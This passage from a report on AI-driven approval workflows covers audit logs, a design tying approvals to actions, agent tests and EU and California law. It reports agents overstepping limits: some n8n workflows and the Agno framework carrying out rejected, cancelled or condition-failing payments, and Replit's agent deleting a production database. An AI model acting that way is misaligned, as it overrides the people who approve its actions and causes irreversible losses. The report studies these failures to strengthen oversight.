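In Microsoft's log, ordinary makers can see only their own runs, so an auditor needs an administrator's rights or an exported copy. People with the right permission can delete entries in bulk, and Microsoft warns that nobody can recover them. Policy admins in ServiceNow can also delete records. A company should regularly copy the records to a place where the people who run the approvals can't change them.

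### Tying the approval to the action

A complete record still doesn't prevent an agent from making a different payment from the one the approver accepted. Bindschaedler and colleagues propose a design that checks the record immediately before the action.

In their design, the agent never holds the password or key needed for the action. A separate program, the adapter, holds it. When a person or an automatic rule makes a decision, the software saves the evidence, the policy version and a digital fingerprint of what was approved. It saves them in a ledger that accepts new entries but no changes to old ones. The adapter then acts only if four conditions hold:

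1. The steps that the workflow actually took included the required approval.
2. The decision used the policy version and the ledger contents that the software fixed at the start.
3. The fingerprint of what the adapter is about to act on matches the approved one. Changing the bank account would change the fingerprint and block the payment.
4. If the decision came from an automatic rule or reused an earlier decision, it met the conditions for doing so.

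The evidence for this design is limited. In the replay, all 252,386 stored items matched their fingerprints, and the program that checks for missing approvals was right on 999 artificial workflow plans. But the researchers haven't compared the design with a real approval system, and it fails if the agent can get the key some other way. It also doesn't check whether a decision was right, so a wrong approval with a perfect record still goes through.

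### Whether the decision controls what happens

Deng, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Authorization for LLM Agents*, tested whether agents do what a user approved and avoid doing what the user refused. They gave three models 100 customer-service tasks from an online shop, such as cancelling an order. Each model received every task twice, once with an approval and once with a refusal. They checked the shop's data instead of relying on the agents' reports.

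The agents completed 293 of 300 approved tasks and carried out none of the 300 refused actions. With no failures in 100 trials per model, the upper bound on each model's rate of carrying out refused actions is still 3.7 percent, by a slightly stricter formula than 3/n. Stopping was reasonable in some of the seven unfinished tasks, for example when the model found a price difference and asked again. In another, the model cancelled one order and then asked for permission to cancel a second that the user had already approved.

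The software around the models caused more trouble. CrewAI, a framework for building agents, recorded approvals correctly but failed to resume the approved step after certain pauses, so it did not carry out 336 of 672 approved actions. Repairing the scheduling fixed all 336 failures.

The researchers also examined public workflows for n8n, an automation tool. In 4 of the 59 workflows that allowed a fair comparison, the protected action went ahead after the person chose "Reject". Three of them, including one that published a social media post, never tested which button the person had pressed. The fourth followed the path for rejections but then wrote "Approved" in the status field. All four contained an approval step, so a check that looked only for that step would have passed them.

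These rates don't carry over to Copilot Studio or ServiceNow, which the study didn't cover. But a company can easily copy the test with planted requests. It submits the same request twice, has one approved and the other refused, and checks whether the payment system would pay the approved one exactly once and the refused one not at all.

### Time to undo a mistake

An audit finding is more useful if the company can still reverse the decision. The company could hold approved payments for three working days and check its sample before releasing them. It might hold a new supplier's first payment longer and pay a $12 taxi fare immediately. For access requests, it can grant rights for 30 days, so that a mistaken approval expires even if nobody finds it. Bindschaedler and colleagues would require every rule that bypasses human approval to have a declared procedure for reversing its effects.

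A delay also gives circumstances time to change. In one of Deng and colleagues' tests, a user approved a bank transfer on condition that a reserve remained in the account. Another payment then used up part of the reserve, but the agent software Agno made the transfer anyway in all four trials with each model. In another test, the user cancelled an approved transfer and approved a different one, but the software made the cancelled transfer before it processed the new message. A company that holds payments should therefore check the conditions again just before paying, and test that cancelling a payment stops it.

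Even when payments are held, an audit of 3 percent of approvals directly stops only about 3 percent of the wrong ones, or about one of the 30 in the expense example. The audit saves more money when one finding leads to others. If the reviewer finds a duplicate hotel bill, for example, ordinary software can search all 9,400 approvals for other duplicates.

### When auditing costs too much

Suppose a human approval costs $15 and an audit check costs $30, because the reviewer has to look up outside evidence. Having people decide 10,000 requests costs $150,000. The 300 checks for a 1 percent bound cost $9,000, and the 2,600 for a 0.1 percent bound cost $78,000. At these prices, auditing costs more than human approval once the company has to check more than half of its requests.

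At a small company, checking can easily cost more than human approval, because the number of checks depends more on the bound than on the number of requests. With 2,000 requests a year, human approval costs $30,000, while a 0.1 percent bound takes about 1,550 checks and costs $46,500. Frequent changes also raise the cost of checking. A company that edits its policy every month and wants a 1 percent bound for each version needs about 3,600 checks a year, which cost $108,000.

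The comparison should also include the losses from wrong decisions. In the expense example, having a person review all 9,400 approved claims would cost $141,000. That would prevent $150,000 in losses if the reviewers caught all 30 bad claims, but only $75,000 if they caught half. Human approval would pay for itself only if the reviewers caught at least 94 percent of the bad claims. The company can measure their catch rate by also planting bad claims among the ones they review.

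## Which approvals must or should stay with a person?

A company can compare costs to decide whether a person or an AI model reviews an expense claim. In some places it can't decide who approves a dismissal that way, because the law requires a person to take part. Other approvals stay with people because a software vendor advises it or the company prefers it. The company can change those, so it needs to know which human approvals the law requires.

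Four requests show how differently the rules apply. An employee asks for two weeks' leave in August. Another claims back $1,200 for a work trip. A supervisor asks to dismiss a warehouse worker for low productivity. An AI agent asks to delete an old table from the company's live database.

### When EU data protection law forbids automatic decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, restricts decisions that software makes about people without human involvement. It applies if three conditions hold, according to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a ruling by the EU's highest court that is better known as SCHUFA, after the credit agency in the case:

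1. There is a decision.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate things like someone's work, finances or behaviour.
3. It has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

The court reads this as a prohibition in principle, so the person doesn't have to object first. The prohibition doesn't apply if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it and provides safeguards, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or on consent must at least let the person give their point of view, contest the decision and have a human intervene. People also have a right to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The notification email in Microsoft's training exercise wouldn't provide this because it leaves out the model's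 reasons.

The SCHUFA case matters for models that only recommend, because the court held that producing a credit score was itself a decision when lenders drew "strongly" on it. A lender had turned down a woman after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a credit agency. When she asked what data it held, SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the details secret and said that its customers made the actual decisions. According to the German court that referred the case, banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score, and the bank couldn't, because it generally doesn't know how the agency calculated it.

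Suppose a model recommends refusing a leave request, and a manager who always follows the model clicks "Reject". After the SCHUFA ruling, the company can't safely assume that her click takes the decision outside Article 22. But the ruling concerned a score that one company sold to another. Here one employer controls the model and the manager and can explain both, so one of the court's main reasons is weaker. To be safe, a company needs managers who look at the evidence and sometimes disagree with the model. Under the UK's version of the law, the explicit test is whether there is "meaningful human involvement", and according to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, anyone judging this must consider how far the decision depends on profiling.

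If a model refuses the two weeks' leave by itself, the first two conditions hold. The third probably depends on why the employee wanted the time, since missing a parent's funeral is far more serious than moving a beach holiday. The company could argue that automatic decisions are necessary for the employment contract, but managers have long decided leave requests without them. Consent is doubtful too, because few employees feel free to refuse their employer. Automatic decisions about sick leave are even harder to justify, since a doctor's note contains health data. Article 22 allows automatic decisions based on such data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest.

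The expense claim is a less clear case. Wrongly refusing a $1,200 claim could leave a low-paid employee short of rent, while refusing a taxi fare probably affects nobody significantly. An approval gives the employee what she asked for, so she has little to contest. Products like Ramp's and Airwallex's, which leave rejections to people, so avoid most of this problem, as long as those people don't just confirm the model's flags.

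A dismissal has legal effects, and it is hard to see how automating that decision could be necessary for the contract it ends. Deleting a database table isn't normally a decision about a person. If the table contains customers' details, the GDPR requires the company to keep them secure and be able to show that it did, but Article 22 doesn't require a person to approve the deletion.

### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

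The EU's AI Act takes a different approach. The text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires that people can effectively oversee a "high-risk" AI system while it is in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people assigned to this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and monitor it for malfunctions
- stay aware that they may rely on it too much
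- interpret its output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse its output, or decide not to use the system
- stop it safely

Article 14 doesn't generally require a person to approve each decision. For remote biometric identification, it does require at least two people to separately confirm an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. It has no similar rule for employment, so an AI approver could decide leave requests alone and still comply with Article 14, provided that someone monitors it and can reverse its decisions. Automatically refusing a leave request might still violate the GDPR.

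For employers, the high-risk category covers AI that evaluates performance, allocates tasks according to behaviour or personal traits, or makes decisions affecting terms of work, promotion or dismissal. An AI approver for dismissals clearly falls in this category. Faegre Drinker's *Draft Commission Guidelines on High-Risk AI* (2026), a law firm's summary of draft guidelines from May, adds that the rules can reach an American company if its system's output is used in the EU.

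The firm's list of examples doesn't include leave requests or expense claims. A scheduler that assigns shifts by punctuality and ratings is high-risk, while a tool that only adds up attendance records isn't. A leave approver that checks an employee's remaining days and the team calendar seems closer to the attendance tool, but it can also refuse leave. If it favours employees with good ratings, it is profiling them and no longer qualifies for the exemption for minor tasks. An expense approver probably isn't high-risk unless the company uses its rejections to evaluate employees.

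The database change is unlikely to be covered even at an electricity company. The Act classifies AI used as a "safety component" of critical infrastructure as high-risk. Under the European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), however, the AI must directly protect people or property from physical harm, and an EU country must have designated the operator as critical. The draft excludes tools used only for cybersecurity and tools that manage trouble tickets. A reviewer model that stops an agent from deleting billing records would therefore not be high-risk, but one that supervises the controls of an emergency shutdown might be.

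The EU has postponed the AI Act's duties for employment and the other listed high-risk uses to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, the Slovenian regulator. White & Case reports in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* that the amending law took effect on 27 July 2026. Article 22 of the GDPR already applies.

### California's law on dismissals

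On 30 September 2026, California's governor signed the "No Robo Bosses Act", which takes effect on 1 July 2027. Its text, in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), forbids employers to rely "solely" on an automated system when they discipline or dismiss an employee. If they rely on it "primarily", a person must corroborate the decision with the data behind it or with other evidence, such as personnel files or witness interviews. If that person can't corroborate the output or finds it misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

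The employer must then give the employee a written notice naming someone to contact, and she can ask for a description of the data about her that the system used. Each violation costs the employer $500. If someone shows in a dispute that the employer used such a system, the employer has to prove that it followed the rules or didn't primarily rely on the system.

Under the California law, a model can still supply most of the case for a dismissal, so CBS News' *Newsom signs laws protecting California workers from AI risks* overstates the change when it says that employers may no longer rely on AI to decide to fire someone. But the duty to corroborate requires more than a manager's signature, and a manager who clicks "Approve" without opening the file hasn't met it. The law has two weaknesses. It doesn't define "primarily relies", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'*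 notes, so employers may claim that they merely consulted the system. The reviewer may also use the same data as the system, so a mistake in that data could go undetected.

The law leaves out leave and expenses. A broader bill, which the governor vetoed in 2025, would have covered virtually all employment decisions, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. But an expense claim can still turn into a disciplinary case. Before a company fires an employee mainly because its AI approver marked her claims as fraudulent, someone has to check the evidence, which will be difficult if the company didn't keep the receipts. The law also excludes "identity and access management tools", so an AI approver for access rights might be exempt even when its refusals stop an employee from doing her job.

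### What the laws leave out

The table shows how the rules would probably apply if a model decided each request alone.

| Request | GDPR Article 22 | AI Act, from December 2027 | California, from July 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks' leave | May forbid an automatic refusal, depending on its consequences | Unclear, but high-risk if the model rates employees | Doesn't apply |
| $1,200 expense claim | May forbid an automatic refusal if the money matters enough to the employee | Probably not high-risk | Applies only if discipline or dismissal follows |
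| Dismissal | Forbidden unless an exception applies | High-risk, so people must be able to oversee the system | Forbidden without a person |
| Deleting a database table | Doesn't normally apply | Not high-risk, unless the model directly protects physical safety | Doesn't apply |

These three laws mostly protect people from decisions about them and do little to protect a company from its own software. When Replit's agent deleted a company's entire production database, for example, none of the three would have required a person to approve the command. Contracts and industry rules may require this approval, and a company has to check those separately.

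A request that looks purely technical can also hide a decision about people. Suppose an agent asks to change a field from "active" to "inactive" in 40 rows of a table. No one's rights are at stake if the rows are old printers, but if they are couriers with low ratings, the agent is suspending 40 people. Automatic suspension of workers based on a performance score is one of the high-risk examples in Faegre Drinker's list. An approver that sees only the command can't tell which case it is, so the company should classify requests by how they affect people, whichever system they come from.

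### Microsoft's warning about finances

Microsoft warns customers in its FAQ against more uses than these laws cover. It says that it didn't design AI approvals for the following uses, or that they may go beyond what the feature can reliably do:

- decisions that affect health, safety, finances or legal status, such as insurance claims, loans and immigration cases
- legal and disciplinary matters, including the interpretation of compliance rules
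- questions of taste or complex trade-offs, such as judging creative work
- decisions that involve personal attributes or possible discrimination
- work in regulated industries, where even routine decisions may need a person
- performance reviews, hiring and decisions about which customers are eligible for something

The same page recommends AI approvals for expense claims, purchase orders, invoices, travel, new vendors, document checks and time off. Taken literally, the warning about decisions that affect finances would rule out the first three.

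Microsoft probably means its warning more narrowly, since it appears under "high-stakes or life-altering decisions", a heading that fits a refused loan better than a $60 dinner claim. On this reading, a company may let a model handle its own routine spending but should keep people in charge of decisions that affect someone's livelihood.

That distinction is sensible, but it doesn't clearly classify all of the recommended uses. Microsoft recommends automatic approval of expense claims only "under certain amounts", yet its recommendation for invoices includes no limit, even though a small supplier may need a $40,000 invoice paid before it can pay its staff. Microsoft also suggests that a model accept or reject new vendors by checking "compliance requirements", although it advises against using a model to interpret compliance rules. A model can check whether a safety certificate is attached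 without interpreting the rules, but it has to interpret them to decide whether a foreign certificate is equivalent, and the workflow won't necessarily stop it from doing so.

Microsoft offers the list as advice and tells customers to assess their own legal obligations. Ignoring the list isn't illegal in itself, but a use that follows it can still be unlawful. For example, time-off requests are on the recommended list, though an automatic refusal of leave might violate Article 22.

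### ApprovalMax's refusal to automate

Vendors also disagree about whether a model should approve anything. ApprovalMax, which makes approval software for finance teams, launched an "Approval Agent" in October 2026. The Paypers reports that the agent compares each bill with earlier ones from the same supplier and shows the approver unusual changes in the amount, frequency, currency or accounting category. It can't approve, reject or change a bill. The company says its customers wanted AI to inform approvals but never to be recorded as having made one. In ServiceNow's Intelligent Approvals, by contrast, the model approves or rejects a request and cancels the pending human approvals.

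Dan Schonfeld, ApprovalMax's finance chief, bases the company's position on the argument that the person who approves an incorrect payment remains accountable for it, and that software can't take over that responsibility. The argument has some merit because a person who expects to answer for a payment has a reason to check it. A company can't discipline a model, and the model loses nothing when a payment goes to the wrong account.

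But the argument shows only that some person must be answerable, and that person doesn't have to approve every bill. Companies already hold managers responsible for payments made by a fixed rule or a junior clerk. The head of the accounts department could answer for an AI approver in the same way if she sets its limits, sees the audit results and can switch it off.

A human signature may also add little scrutiny. The testers in Anthropic's study approved most of the dangerous commands they saw. Schonfeld himself says that people check thoroughly when they have time and rely on memory when they don't. An approver with 200 bills and one free hour has 18 seconds for each, so she will probably open the few that the agent flagged and approve the rest. The records will show 200 human approvals, although the agent's comparison was the only check on most of them. Recording those approvals as automatic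 would be more useful to an auditor, because it would show which bills nobody had examined.

The company can test whether she reads the unflagged bills by planting a few bad ones among them.

ApprovalMax's design still has an advantage over automatic approval, because a mistake by the model can't send out money by itself. It also addresses what Schonfeld considers the main problem, that approvers usually have the authority to reject a bill but lack the information. For a firm with 20 bills a week, this seems clearly better than letting a model decide. A firm with 2,000 would need enough approvers to read them all, or people would mostly sign bills they hadn't read. It would do better to automate the small, routine bills and give people time for the rest. Emily Nash-Walker of Tungsten Automation, which sells invoice software, describes a similar division to PYMNTS, with people reviewing large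 amounts and payments to unusual places. Each of these vendors is recommending the kind of product it sells.

### Choosing who decides

When the law lets a company choose which approvals stay with a person, the company should first consider how the decision affects people's rights. If a refusal could mean someone loses their job, pay or leave, it should come from a person who has looked at the evidence. The model can usually approve leave requests by itself, but a manager should decide when requests clash. For example, if only one of two colleagues can be away at Christmas, approving the first request means refusing the second.

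A mistake is reversible only if someone notices it in time and the company can undo it. The company can recover an overpaid expense if someone finds the error, but a payment to a fraudster's account usually becomes unrecoverable within days. The $1,200 claim is therefore a reasonable candidate for automatic approval with an audit, while the first payment to a new bank account should wait for a person's approval.

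The possible loss is often larger than the amount on the request. A model that misreads one rule can approve 400 claims of $250 before anyone notices, a total of $100,000. The company can limit this loss by capping the total the model may approve in a day and sending any requests beyond that to a person. A large request can also be fairly harmless. Moving $1 million between two of the company's own accounts is easy to reverse, and a fixed rule can check both account numbers.

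A company doesn't need a model to apply a policy that can be written as a formula. For any other policy, it can test whether the wording is clear enough for a model by giving the same 50 requests to two experienced approvers who don't confer. If they disagree on ten of them, the policy doesn't settle those cases, and a model would have to guess. The company should then rewrite the policy or leave such requests to people.

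An agent may make too many requests for a person to review them all. It is better to restrict what the agent can do, let a reviewer model handle ordinary requests, and require a person's approval for a short list of actions, such as deleting data from a live database. The approver should be an engineer who knows the database, and the request should include how many rows would be deleted, which programs still use the table, and when someone last restored a backup successfully. The agent doesn't need her approval to delete the same table from a disposable test copy.
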